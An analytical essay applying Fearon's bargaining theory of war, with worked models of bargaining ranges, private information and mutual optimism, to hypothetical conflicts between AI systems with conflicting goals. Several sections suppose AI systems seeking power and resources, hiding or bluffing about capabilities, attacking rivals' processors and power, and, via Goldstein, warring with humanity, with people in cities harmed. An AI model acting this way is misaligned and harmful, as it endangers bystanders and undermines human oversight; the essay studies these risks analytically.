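# Private information about strength, and the incentive to misrepresent it, as a cause of war between AI systems

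## Why costly war between rational rivals needs explaining

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational opponents who foresee the damage should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves each of them better off than a fight would. One of the main explanations political scientists give for why such opponents still go to war is that they have private information about their strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. The standard account is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, which is about war between states. AI researchers have since used his account to ask whether advanced AI systems with conflicting goals would fight.

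AI systems intelligent enough to see that war is wasteful might still fight instead of bargaining. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining well is a distinct skill that does not come automatically with intelligence. Humans are competent at most things they attempt, yet they have fought wars throughout their history. The causes of failure listed in the work include false beliefs about what the other side can do and the inability to commit credibly to an agreement.

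### The AI rivals

A and B are two AI systems that have conflicting goals, can harm each other, and have no authority above them that could enforce an agreement. A war is any fight between them that destroys part of what they dispute. Saying that a system "wants" or "expects" something means only that it chooses the actions that best serve its goals, given the probabilities it assigns to their results.

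The pair is hypothetical, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of AI agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to commanders in battle. The paper uses "conflict" only for cases where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, not for cases where agents with a shared goal fail to coordinate. Two systems can have conflicting goals even if nothing has gone wrong inside either one. If their owners' interests clash, perfect obedience to those owners would not prevent conflict. A system may also have picked up goals in training that nobody intended.

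In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's account to a war between AI systems and people, and much of his description carries over to two AI systems. He considers systems with conflicting goals, the ability to anticipate an opponent's decisions and plan around them, and roughly human-level power. Bargaining models are of little use when one side is vastly stronger, because that side loses almost nothing by crushing the weaker one and so has little reason to negotiate. A side could be a single program, a swarm of identical copies acting together, or a corporation of different systems under some common structure.

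Goldstein explains what AI systems would dispute with an argument that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. More power, autonomy and resources help a system reach almost any final goal, so two systems with unrelated goals can want the same data centre. They could dispute computing power, the energy that feeds it or, at the largest scale, control of the future, meaning the say over which goals the world's resources serve from then on.

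Goldstein expects the fighting to be largely digital, over access to crucial information or control of large parts of the internet. Two AI rivals might seize or disable each other's processors, corrupt software, or cut off electricity. These attacks would ruin hardware and reduce running time. People could suffer much of the harm, since data centres may be in cities.

### Why some deal beats war for both sides

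Fearon points out that once a war is over, both sides would have done better to reach the same result without the losses of fighting. Both know this before the war starts, so an explanation of war has to identify what stops them from agreeing in advance.

Several familiar explanations of war do not show why rational rivals would fight instead of settling. Without a higher authority, nothing prevents a rival from using force, but that does not explain why anyone would choose a method that is costly whoever wins. Showing that each side expects to gain more from war than it loses is also not enough, because this compares war only with the status quo and not with the settlements the rivals could have reached instead.

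A small model makes the point exact. Let the prize have size 1, and let *x* be the share that goes to A, so that B gets 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B, both greater than zero and both in the same units as the prize. What each side can expect from war is then:

- for A: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − c_A = *p* − c_A
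- for B: 1 − *p* − c_B

These are the rivals' reservation values, the smallest shares they would accept rather than fight. A prefers a settlement to war when *x* > *p* − c_A. B prefers one when 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − c_B, or equivalently when *x* < *p* + c_B. Any division that gives A a share between these two bounds is therefore better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists as long as fighting costs anything.

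He illustrates it with two players who must divide $100. Either can refuse to agree and go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

If A has an 80 per cent chance of victory, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so the range becomes the splits that give A between $60 and $100. A's greater strength moves the range in A's favour but doesn't remove it. If the odds are even again but war costs each side only $1, the range shrinks to the splits that give A between $49 and $51. When war costs little, there is little room for a deal, and any mistake about where the range lies is more dangerous.

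c_A measures A's losses from war relative to what A stands to gain, so a rival that cares intensely about the prize has a low c_A even if the fight would do it great damage. Resolve is this willingness to bear the costs of war for the thing in dispute. c_A also includes only losses that matter to A. If a fight between two AI systems blacked out a city, and neither system's goals gave any weight to the city, the damage would not widen the bargaining range.

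Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses a variant in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize itself, which suits a fight over computing hardware rather well. If A wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. With even odds and a fifth of the hardware lost, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of that range, 0.2, equals the fraction of the hardware that war would destroy.

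### Whether the assumptions hold for AI systems

This result needs three substantive assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks is demanding for states. Some of them carry over to AI systems better than others.

Fearon assumes that there is one true probability, *p*, that A would win, and that both sides know it exists even if neither knows its value. This seems a safe assumption for AI rivals. Goldstein argues that the outcome of a war with AI systems would be hard to predict because tests of AI capability translate badly into chances of victory, the weapons would be new, and there would be no earlier wars to learn from. Most of these reasons also apply to a war between two AI systems, but they only make *p* hard to estimate and don't imply that it doesn't exist. The two sides' estimates may still disagree. If A and B each felt sure of winning Fearon's $100, each would hold out for $80, and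 no split could satisfy both. A bargaining range would still exist at the true odds, but they would fail to see it.

The assumption about gambling is less secure for AI systems. Fearon supposes that each side likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. He defends this for states by pointing out that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, so one who preferred the even chance would be like a compulsive gambler, staking the regime again and again. We can't presume this of an AI system, whose goals depend on its training. A system that wants some event never to happen anywhere might gain almost nothing unless it controls almost everything. Another might be completely satisfied with a modest share of the world's computing power. The second system would be very averse to risk, which widens the range of deals that both sides prefer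 to war. Two risk-averse rivals would both prefer some deals even to a war without costs.

Suppose that A and B both have a taste for gambling, so that a share *x* of the prize is worth only *x*² to each. With even odds and a cost of 0.2, war is worth 0.3 to each side. To match that, each needs a share of about 0.55, since 0.55² is about 0.3. Two such shares add up to more than the whole, so no fixed division satisfies both. Powell replies that because fighting is costly, there are still agreements that both sides prefer to it. For example, if A and B toss a coin for the entire prize instead of fighting, the toss is worth 0.5 to each. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still get 0.3 by fighting. A taste for gambling therefore makes peace harder to keep, though it does not eliminate the settlements that both would prefer to war.

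The remaining assumption is that the prize can be divided. Computing power and energy can be divided very finely, into processor-hours and kilowatt-hours. Control of the future may also be divisible, into shares of resources, regions or periods, though it sounds like something only one side can have. Fearon is generally sceptical that disputes are indivisible, because most have many dimensions, the parties can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, and when only two outcomes are possible they can draw lots or take turns. He notes that Mafia bosses avoided expensive internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

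Some disputes between AI systems would be hard to settle this way, such as whether one of them may keep the means to switch the other off. The chapter *Conflict* in the AI Safety Book lists indivisibility as a separate cause of conflict between AI agents. Powell's answer looks stronger. A lottery over an indivisible prize is still better for both sides than a fight over it, and the problem, as with the coin toss, is that nobody can hold the loser to the result.

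Fearon also treats each side as a single decision-maker that bears the losses from its own wars. He sets aside the many real cases in which leaders take the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. A single AI system may fit this simplification better than any government does, though a loose federation of systems might not.

### The two mechanisms that remain

If some deals are better than war for both sides, rational rivals who still fight must have either failed to find such a deal or been unable to keep to one. Fearon concludes that this can happen in essentially two ways. The rivals may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal.

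A commitment problem arises when both sides can see a settlement that beats war, but at least one of them would have reason to break it later. This can happen even when both sides are fully informed. If A's capabilities are growing fast, A can promise today to leave B a fair share next year, but by then A will be strong enough to demand more, and nobody will be there to stop it. If B's expected decline is large enough compared with the losses from fighting, B does better to fight now. The same problem can arise when the disputed resource is itself a source of strength, as processors would be for AI systems, because conceding some today weakens B in every later negotiation. A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect, since each side must then get more out of peace to make a surprise attack unattractive. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) illustrates commitment problems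 with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both players already know everything about the game, so better understanding or communication would not help them.

In Fearon's basic model, two fully informed rivals never fight. Ignorance alone does not explain war, because A and B both lose by fighting and could tell each other how strong they are and what they would fight for. Fearon argues that a rival can gain in bargaining by bluffing or hiding its capabilities, which keeps the two from sharing this information or from being believed when they do.

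AI researchers have kept this division. Hammond and colleagues list information asymmetries and commitment as separate risk factors, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) sorts the remedies in the same way. Commitment problems often call for a device that restricts what an agent can do or penalises it for breaking its word. For information problems, earlier experiments with AI agents have found that it helps if agents can communicate and if they can reason about their opponents. But communication can only help where the listener has some reason to believe the speaker, and two rivals dividing a prize, each with private information about its own strength, may have very little reason to believe each other.

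## What private information about strength is

Private information is something that one rival knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. If A has secretly tested a new method of attack and knows that it works, A has private information. If neither A nor B knows whether the method will work, both are uncertain but neither has private information, and they may well agree on the odds of victory.

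Game theorists represent private information about strength with types, which are the possible versions of a rival, such as weak or strong, that its opponent cannot tell apart. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay give each side a range of types and assume a common prior, meaning that both sides start with the same probabilities for every combination of types. Each side then learns its own type but not its opponent's.

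Suppose that A has built a tool for breaking into B's systems, and B has built backups that would let it recover. At first, both sides think the tool and the backups each have an even chance of working. If the tool works and the backups fail, A would win a war with probability 0.8. If the tool fails and the backups work, A would win with probability 0.2. In the other two cases, each side would win with probability 0.5. A then tests its tool in secret and finds that it works, and B does the same with its backups. A does not know whether the backups work, so it averages 0.8 and 0.5 and puts its chance of winning at 0.65. B does not know whether the tool works, so it also puts its own chance at 0.65. The two estimates add up to 1.3, although each side's true chance is 0.5.

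Fearon notes that when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, the bargaining range shrinks and can disappear. Let e_A and e_B be those estimates, and c_A and c_B the sides' costs of war. Their reservation values are then e_A − c_A and e_B − c_B. A split can satisfy both only if e_A + e_B − 1, the combined overestimate, is no greater than c_A + c_B, the combined cost of war. In the example, each side estimates its chance at 0.65, so the combined overestimate is 0.3. If war costs each side 0.2, a deal is still possible. If it costs each side 0.1, both demand at least 0.55 and no split is possible.

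### Bias, different reasoning and different facts

Rivals can disagree about who would win because at least one of them is biased. Leaders may believe nationalist rhetoric about the courage of their own soldiers. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed such disagreements on moods with no basis in fact, crowd psychology, and the tendency of leaders to surround themselves with people who agree with them. An AI system could also be biased, for example if its training rewarded confident predictions of its own success.

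War is complicated enough that two competent analysts who know the same facts about weapons and tactics may still disagree about how a battle would go. Fearon attributes this to bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well anyone can work through a hard problem.

Two sides can also disagree about their relative strength because they have different facts. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan's far better intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Japanese leaders also knew much more than the Russians did about how far a decade of reform and training had improved Japan's largely untested army.

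Fearon counts a disagreement as fully rational only if the two sides have different information. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should have the same beliefs about it, so if they disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Fearon calls this definition of rationality strict but standard. He finds it entirely plausible that people with the same information reason differently about war, but he excludes such cases because he wants to know whether war can happen when nobody makes a mistake.

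Private information alone does not settle that question. A rational rival should distrust its own estimate, because it knows the other side has facts it lacks. If A and B exchanged their test results, without showing how the tool or the backups work, each would estimate even odds. With costs of 0.1 each, they could then agree on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. Economists' explanation of expensive trials changed in the same way. They first attributed such trials to the two sides' different expectations of the verdict, and later traced those expectations to private information about the strength of each side's case.

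The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a related result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two agents with a common prior cannot have different estimates of the probability of the same event if both estimates are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both agents know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose A and B each learn for certain that the other puts its own chance of winning at 0.65. A can work out that B would have said 0.35 if B's backups had failed, so A concludes that the backups work and lowers its own estimate to 0.5. B reasons the same way about A's tool and also reaches 0.5, though neither has seen the other's test results.

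Under Harsanyi's principle, rational agents with the same facts do not disagree. Aumann's theorem rules out open disagreement even when their facts differ, but it applies only if each side really knows the other's estimate. If one side suspected that the other had inflated its estimate, it would learn much less from that estimate.

### Hidden strength, hidden resolve and hidden weak points

Hidden strength affects *p*, the chance that A wins. For example, A may have found a way to run twice as many copies of itself on the same processors. If B doesn't know this, it underestimates A's chance of winning and overestimates its own. Fey and Ramsay call the two sides' values for war interdependent in this case, because A's strength affects what each side can expect from fighting.

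A side's hidden resolve affects only its own cost of war. Suppose B has many copies of itself in reserve and its goals give little weight to losing some of them. A may know the exact odds of winning, and so what war is worth to A, but not the smallest share B would accept. Blainey thought that rivals who agreed on their relative strength were very unlikely to fight. Fearon replies that they could still go to war because one misjudges the other's resolve. His examples include Japan in 1941, which on one common account misjudged American willingness to fight a long war in the Pacific, and the United States in Korea, which misjudged China's willingness to defend the North.

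A hidden weak point is a fact about strength that changes the odds once the other side learns it. Suppose that a flaw in B's access software would let an intruder shut down all its processors. While only B knows about the flaw, it has little effect on who would win. If A learns of it, A's chance of winning might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. B therefore cannot correct A's estimate by disclosing the flaw without making itself easier to defeat. A has a similar problem if it has discovered the flaw and B has not. Once A proves that it knows, B can repair the software and remove A's advantage. A count of processors is easier to share because revealing it does not change the odds.

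### The dispute over mutual optimism

Blainey claimed that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." In this explanation, which political scientists call mutual optimism, both sides expect to do well by fighting, so neither will offer what the other demands. Blainey attributed the optimism to irrational moods. Scholars have disputed whether rational rivals could also go to war for this reason.

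Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argue that they could not. They begin with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. The two compete only if both agree, in which case the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, and each player pays a fee of less than one-sixth.

If Alice has rolled a 4 and thinks only about her own die, she should play. Three of Bob's possible numbers are lower than hers and two are higher, so she gains one-sixth on average, more than the fee. But Bob will also refuse to play with a 3 or less. If he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4, and Alice's 4 cannot win. Both players should therefore refuse to play with a 4. The same reasoning then rules out a 5, because it could only tie or lose against the remaining numbers. Two 6s would tie, and a tie still costs the fee, so neither player ever agrees to play, whatever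 the roll.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result for war. They assume that both sides have a common prior, that both know when war is about to happen, and that either can choose a peaceful settlement instead. The settlement may depend on the rivals' true strengths, but not on which of them asked for it or how.

The proof is by contradiction. Consider all the situations in which war breaks out. In each of them, both sides must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling, given what they know. Because both know that war is coming, the same must hold on average over all these situations:

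- A's chance of winning ≥ A's share in a settlement + c_A
- B's chance of winning ≥ B's share in a settlement + c_B

Adding the two lines gives 1 ≥ 1 + c_A + c_B, because the chances of winning sum to 1 and so do the shares. This is impossible when war is costly.

The theorem holds even under some failures of rationality, such as sometimes ignoring bad news or missing what could be inferred from silence, as long as the rivals never rule out the true situation and their information has a certain nested structure. Fey and Ramsay reject the idea that two rational rivals could both enter a war expecting to gain from it. If both could see that war was coming and had a hotline between them, at least one would want to call with an offer that the other would accept. Fey and Ramsay do not conclude that private information is unimportant.

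Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), defend the older explanation. They use a standard bargaining model in which A makes B a single offer, and war follows if B refuses. B knows whether it is strong or weak, but A does not. If A thinks B is probably strong, it makes an offer that either type would accept. If A is confident that B is weak, it makes a smaller offer, which a weak B accepts and a strong B refuses. War happens in this model exactly when A is optimistic and B is strong, so Slantchev and Tarar call mutual optimism necessary and sufficient for war.

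Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models like this. B's refusal would show A that B is strong, and A would then want to make a better offer, but the model does not allow one. Slantchev and Tarar answer that the objection depends on there being only two types. In their example, B's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, war costs each side 0.1, and A gives the middle type a probability of one-third. If A gives the strongest type a probability below 0.4, it makes the lowest offer. After a refusal, A knows that B is not the weakest type, but it still thinks the middle type likely enough to try the middle offer next, which the strongest type would also refuse.

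They also test what happens if A can always prevent war by making another offer. A is content with the existing division, but B would rather fight than accept it. B cannot attack without A's consent, so A can keep making offers and has no reason to concede anything. The existing division lasts forever, whatever either side knows about the other.

The two camps differ on whether one side can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's model, it can. Slantchev and Tarar show what follows from this with an example that has no private information. Each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 and loses 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. If the settlement gives B only 0.2, B prefers war. But A can choose the settlement and B has to accept it, so war cannot happen. The model also assumes that behaviour during the crisis cannot change the terms of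 settlement. Slantchev and Tarar find that dropping either assumption allows war when the rivals are optimistic enough.

They add that Fey and Ramsay's result comes from the economics of trade, where it makes more sense. A trader who suspects that the other side knows something it doesn't can decline the deal, but a rival that declines a war may be attacked anyway.

Slantchev and Tarar's assumption that one side can start a war alone is more realistic for AI rivals, because A can attack B's processors without B's agreement and no authority exists to stop it. But they define optimism rather broadly. In their main model, only B has private information, and A counts as optimistic when it is confident that B is the weaker type, even if A would probably lose to either type. Fey and Ramsay argue that when one side can start a war alone, there will always be cases in which only one side expects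 to do well, so the optimism need not be mutual.

Much of this disagreement is about what to call the cause of war, and a dispute over the name does not undermine the connection between private information and war. In the model that Slantchev and Tarar defend, A risks a low offer because it does not know B's type, and may regret the offer as soon as B refuses.

### What would be private between AI systems

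Goldstein expects AI systems and humanity to disagree about who would win a war between them. He cites poor tests, new weapons, the lack of earlier wars and the opacity of AI systems. Because an AI system's strategies emerge from training and are not written in advance by a designer, outsiders have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in circumstances unlike their training. They may make decisions in nanoseconds and be immune to biological weapons.

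He accepts that these difficulties might affect both sides equally and leave them in agreement about the odds, so he gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems and humans may analyse data in very different ways. Humans may think of AI systems as docile servants and treat their own victory as certain. Either side may also bluff, which may have a larger effect than usual when there is already so much uncertainty.

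Several of these reasons are much weaker between two AI systems. Both run on chips and act quickly, so each can judge an attack on the other partly by considering the same attack on itself. Human contempt for machines also has no obvious counterpart between them. The lack of earlier wars still applies, but it gives neither side private information.

Opacity can be a source of private information between AI systems too, but a system may understand its own network no better than its engineers do. If neither A nor B can predict how A would perform in a war, they share the same uncertainty. A gains private information when it can experiment on itself, for instance by having copies of itself attack its own defences thousands of times and keeping the results secret. B could do the same only if it had a copy of A. A public test score may be little help to anyone in predicting how A would fight,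 but A could learn a good deal from its private trials.

B could probably make a fair guess at how much hardware its rival A has, because a data centre is a large building with a large supply of electricity. B would find it harder to tell what A's software can do with that hardware. Goldstein expects AI abilities to improve in sudden jumps as systems train on more data and computing power. If so, B's estimate of A's strength could be accurate one month and badly wrong the next, and only A would know.

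How much is private also depends on how alike the rivals are. If A and B are copies of the same model, each knows the other's general abilities and many of its weak points by knowing its own. Their private information would mostly be what each has learned or done since they separated, such as which passwords it has obtained or where it keeps its backups. Two systems from different developers would have far more private information.

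### Whether separately trained systems would share a common prior

Two AI systems could also analyse evidence in different ways, but this is not private information in Fearon's sense. His account assumes that rivals start from a common prior and differ only in what they have since learned. Two AI systems trained separately might not fit that assumption.

Part of the difference between them could still count as information. If A and B started alike but one read documents that the other did not, they could in principle share the documents. Developers also train many systems on much of the same public text, which would bring their beliefs closer together. But two systems can also differ in network design, training method, or what their developers rewarded, and these differences affect what each concludes from the same evidence. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether A and B would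 still disagree after telling each other everything they knew.

The lack of earlier wars matters more when rivals have different priors than when they share one. Suppose that A would be the attacker, and that training has given A the beliefs it would hold if it had watched four contests and seen the attacker win three. Training has given B the beliefs it would hold if it had seen the attacker win one of four. With no real contests to learn from, each puts its own chance of winning at 75 per cent. If both then watched 100 real contests in which the attacker won 50, each would lower that estimate to 51 per cent. Shared experience reduces the disagreement that comes from different priors, but AI rivals would have little of it.

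Fey and Ramsay accept that the war they ruled out may occur, even in their own model, if rivals have different priors, meaning different starting beliefs that no information explains. They cite work by Smith and Stam (2004) in which it does. They also prove that every model with different priors and perfect reasoning is equivalent to one with a common prior and flawed processing of information. Describing two AI systems as starting from different beliefs is therefore strategically the same as describing them as handling evidence differently.

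Goldstein recommends designing AI systems to analyse information in ways similar to humans, which would make it easier for them to agree with humans. If several developers did this, their systems might also agree more with one another. The agreement would not have to be perfect, because when war costs each side 0.1, a deal is possible as long as the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.2.

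## How hidden strength leads to a fight, and what the fight reveals

Two rivals who share a common prior and make no mistakes can still go to war, because a better deal can be worth the risk. In the model that Slantchev and Tarar defend, for example, A makes one offer, and war follows if B refuses it. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.6 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong B, and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A knows only how likely each type is.

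A weak B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from war, so it accepts any share of at least 0.3. A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and refuses anything smaller. A therefore has only two offers worth considering, 0.3 and 0.6. Offering 0.4 or 0.5 would get the same response as offering 0.3 and leave A with less. Offering less than 0.3 would mean war with either type, which is worse for A than settling with the weak one.

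### The gamble

If A offers 0.6, both types accept and A keeps 0.4 for certain. If A offers 0.3, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Let *q* be the probability that B is strong. On average, the low offer is then worth this much to A:

0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q* = 0.7 − 0.5*q*

This is more than 0.4 whenever *q* is below 0.6. In that case A makes the low offer, and war follows with probability *q*.

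When *q* is 0.5, the low offer gives A 0.45 on average, 0.05 more than the safe offer. But half the time it leads to a war that destroys 0.2, so the two sides together lose 0.1 on average. B loses 0.15 on average, because a weak B gets 0.3 instead of 0.6. A strong B gets 0.6 whether it settles or fights.

If B refuses, A will wish it had offered 0.6, but the low offer was still the right choice given what A knew. A needed to know B's type, not to reason more carefully. It would then offer 0.3 to a weak B and 0.6 to a strong one, and never fight. At *q* = 0.5 this would give A 0.55 on average, so the knowledge would be worth 0.1 to A, as much as war destroys on average. But A cannot learn B's type just by asking, since a weak B would gain 0.3 by pretending to be strong.

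The risk of war rises with *q*, the chance that B is strong, until *q* reaches about 0.6, and then drops to zero. At *q* = 0.59, A still makes the low offer, and war follows 59 per cent of the time. At *q* = 0.61, A makes the safe offer and there is no war. A small piece of news about B can therefore create or remove a large risk of war.

### When the gamble pays

Let A's chance of winning be p_w against a weak B and p_s against a strong B, and let *D* be the gap between them, p_w − p_s. The safe offer gives B exactly what a strong B expects from war, 1 − p_s − c_B, and leaves A with p_s + c_B. Compared with this, the low offer has two possible results for A:

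- if B is weak, A keeps p_w + c_B, which is *D* more
- if B is strong, A fights and expects p_s − c_A, which is c_A + c_B less

The gamble pays when (1 − *q*) × *D* is greater than *q* × (c_A + c_B). Rearranged, the condition is:

*q* < *D* / (*D* + c_A + c_B)

In the example, this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. B's cost of war discourages A from gambling as much as A's own cost does, because the safe offer lets A keep everything the two sides save by not fighting.

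| A's chance against a weak B | A's chance against a strong B | Cost of war to each side | A gambles if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The threshold rises if war does less damage or if the gap in ability between a weak B and a strong B is wider. If war does only 0.01 of damage to each side, A makes the low offer even when it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that B is strong, and they fight 90 per cent of the time. AI rivals might be in this position. Digital fighting could leave most of the hardware intact, and any damage would be small next to a prize like control of the future. Secret improvements in software would widen the gap in ability.

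The same formula applies to hidden resolve. If A knows its chance of winning but not B's cost of war, *D* is the difference between B's two possible costs, and c_B is the lower one.

In Fearon's version of the model, A seizes a share of the prize instead of making an offer. An AI system might, for example, take over some of a rival's processors. B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. B's cost of war can take any value in a range, so the risk of war increases gradually with the size of the share A seizes. Fearon proves that A always runs some risk of war if its own cost of war is small enough.

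Suppose both sides know that A would win with probability 0.5, and B's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. If A's cost is 0.1, its best choice under Fearon's formula is to take 0.65, and B then fights with probability 0.375. If A's cost is 0.2, A takes 0.6 and the probability of war is 0.25. If A's cost were 0.4 or more, it would take only 0.5 and there would be no risk of war.

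### Who makes the offers, and how often

The threshold in the example depends on A making the only offer. Suppose instead that B makes a single demand, and A must either accept it or go to war. If both types of B demand the same share, A learns nothing about B's type from the demand. At *q* = 0.5, A would win a war with probability 0.45 on average, so it expects 0.35 from fighting and will accept a share of 0.35. That leaves B with 0.65, more than either type would expect from war.

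Peace is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, as long as A would refuse any larger demand. When A makes the offer, the same two rivals fight half the time. But if *q* is below one-third, A expects more than 0.4 from war, which leaves too little for a strong B to accept.

The number of offers also matters. If A could raise its offer after a refusal, and B lost nothing by refusing, a weak B would turn down 0.3 and wait for 0.6. The low offer separates a weak B from a strong one only if B loses something by refusing it.

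Many models of war allow only one offer before fighting starts. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, point out that this assumption builds in a trade-off between getting a better deal and risking war, although real crises often go differently. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, Germany first demanded the whole French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco. After several offers and counteroffers, it settled for considerably less without fighting.

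In their own model, the two sides take turns making offers for as long as they like, and either can start a war at any time. One side is dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than keep the existing division, and its opponent does not know how costly war would be for the dissatisfied side. There are always equilibria in which a low first offer leads to war. But if the dissatisfied side cares enough about the future, there are also equilibria in which it responds to a low offer with a counteroffer that its opponent accepts, avoiding war.

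Where peaceful equilibria and equilibria with a risk of war both exist, Leventoğlu and Tarar find the peaceful ones more plausible. They conclude that private information leads to war only in combination with another factor, usually one that makes a side impatient. A side may be impatient because its leader expects to lose power soon, its opponent is gathering allies during the talks, or messages take a long time to arrive.

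AI rivals could exchange offers in a fraction of a second, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting for the next one. They might still be impatient if one of them was growing stronger quickly. The peaceful equilibria also come from a model where only the cost of war is hidden, and Fey and Ramsay find that disputes are much harder to settle peacefully when strength is hidden.

### Fighting as a source of information

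In the one-offer model, war ends the bargaining. But Wagner (2000) observes in *Bargaining and War* that nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop, not because they can no longer fight. He argues that fighting is therefore part of the bargaining that leads to a settlement, not an alternative to it. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how political scientists once saw war as a contest for victory and now see it as a failure of bargaining. On Wagner's account, the bargaining can continue after that failure, and fighting may help it succeed.

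Fighting can help by revealing strength. Suppose the war between A and B is a series of clashes, and A wins each with probability 0.6 if B is weak and 0.3 if B is strong. A starts with *q* at 0.5 and keeps making the low offer until *q* passes 0.6. The example leaves out what A could learn from B's refusals, since a weak B might refuse too.

If A loses the first clash, the probability that B is strong rises to 0.35 / 0.55, or about 0.64, and A makes the higher offer. If A wins, the probability falls to one-third and A has more reason to hold out. A more confident A, starting with *q* at 0.3, has to lose three clashes in a row before it makes the higher offer.

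Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, builds a model in which rivals learn from both the fighting and the talks. They take turns making offers, and each refusal leads to a battle over one military objective. A side that captures every objective wins the war. One side's chance of winning each battle depends on whether it is weak, moderately strong or strong, and only that side knows which it is.

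Battles give the uninformed side evidence that its opponent cannot easily fake. A weak side can copy a strong side's demands, but not for long, because it usually loses the battles that follow. The evidence is noisy, though, since a weak side sometimes wins. Behaviour at the negotiating table is easier to manipulate, but Slantchev finds that in equilibrium it is more informative than battles, because turning down a decent offer means fighting another battle, which a strong side can withstand more easily than a weak one.

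He concludes that fighting stops being useful once the two sides agree closely enough on how likely the various outcomes are, even if neither is convinced that it will lose. A side can also start a war without expecting to win. If a stronger rival slightly overestimates a weak side, the weak side can gain by fighting briefly and then settling on better terms than it could have had from a rival that knew its true strength.

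Slantchev also finds that wars last longer when the possible types differ more in strength. This is not obvious, because a wider gap makes each battle more informative. If A beats a weak B with probability 0.8 and a strong B with probability 0.2, a single defeat for A multiplies the odds that B is strong by four, compared with 1.75 in the earlier example. But a wider gap also gives a strong side more to gain from proving its strength, and gives its opponent more to gain from finding out whether it faces a weak side.

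Slantchev (2006) corrected an error in the proof. In the original calculation, the uninformed side did not infer from a reasonable counteroffer that its opponent was only moderately strong, as it should have. In the corrected proof, a moderately strong side that is patient enough makes the same unreasonable demands as a strong one, so the uninformed side can't tell them apart until its own next offer. Slantchev maintains that his main conclusions still hold, and adds that the more patient the two sides are, the longer they take to agree.

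Patience therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, patient rivals can talk until they agree while the existing division stays in place. In Slantchev's model, every refusal brings a battle, so rivals willing to wait for a better deal fight longer. Which model fits AI rivals better depends on whether they can avoid fighting while they negotiate.

Governments may not learn the way these models assume. Fearon argues that if hidden strength strongly affected the odds of victory, leaders should become less confident of winning whenever an opponent refuses to back down. He wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revised their view of an opponent's resolve. He therefore suggests that disagreements about strength may come more from differences in reasoning than from private information.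 Clashes could reduce these differences too, as they do in Smith and Stam's model.

### The problem of long wars

If fighting reveals strength and rational rivals can make offers in quick succession, they should not need to fight for long. In Powell's 2004 model, when offers come quickly, rivals with hidden strength may fight briefly, while those with hidden costs of fighting avoid war altogether.

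Wars often last for years. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, points out that the two sides can go for months or years without making a serious offer, meaning one the other side might accept. In most models of bargaining during war, the sides make serious offers throughout, so the war could end at any time. Distrust explains some of the gap between these models and real wars. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely because they did not believe Hitler would keep an agreement. But distrust alone does not explain why many long wars end in a negotiated settlement, often after the two sides seem to have learned something by fighting.

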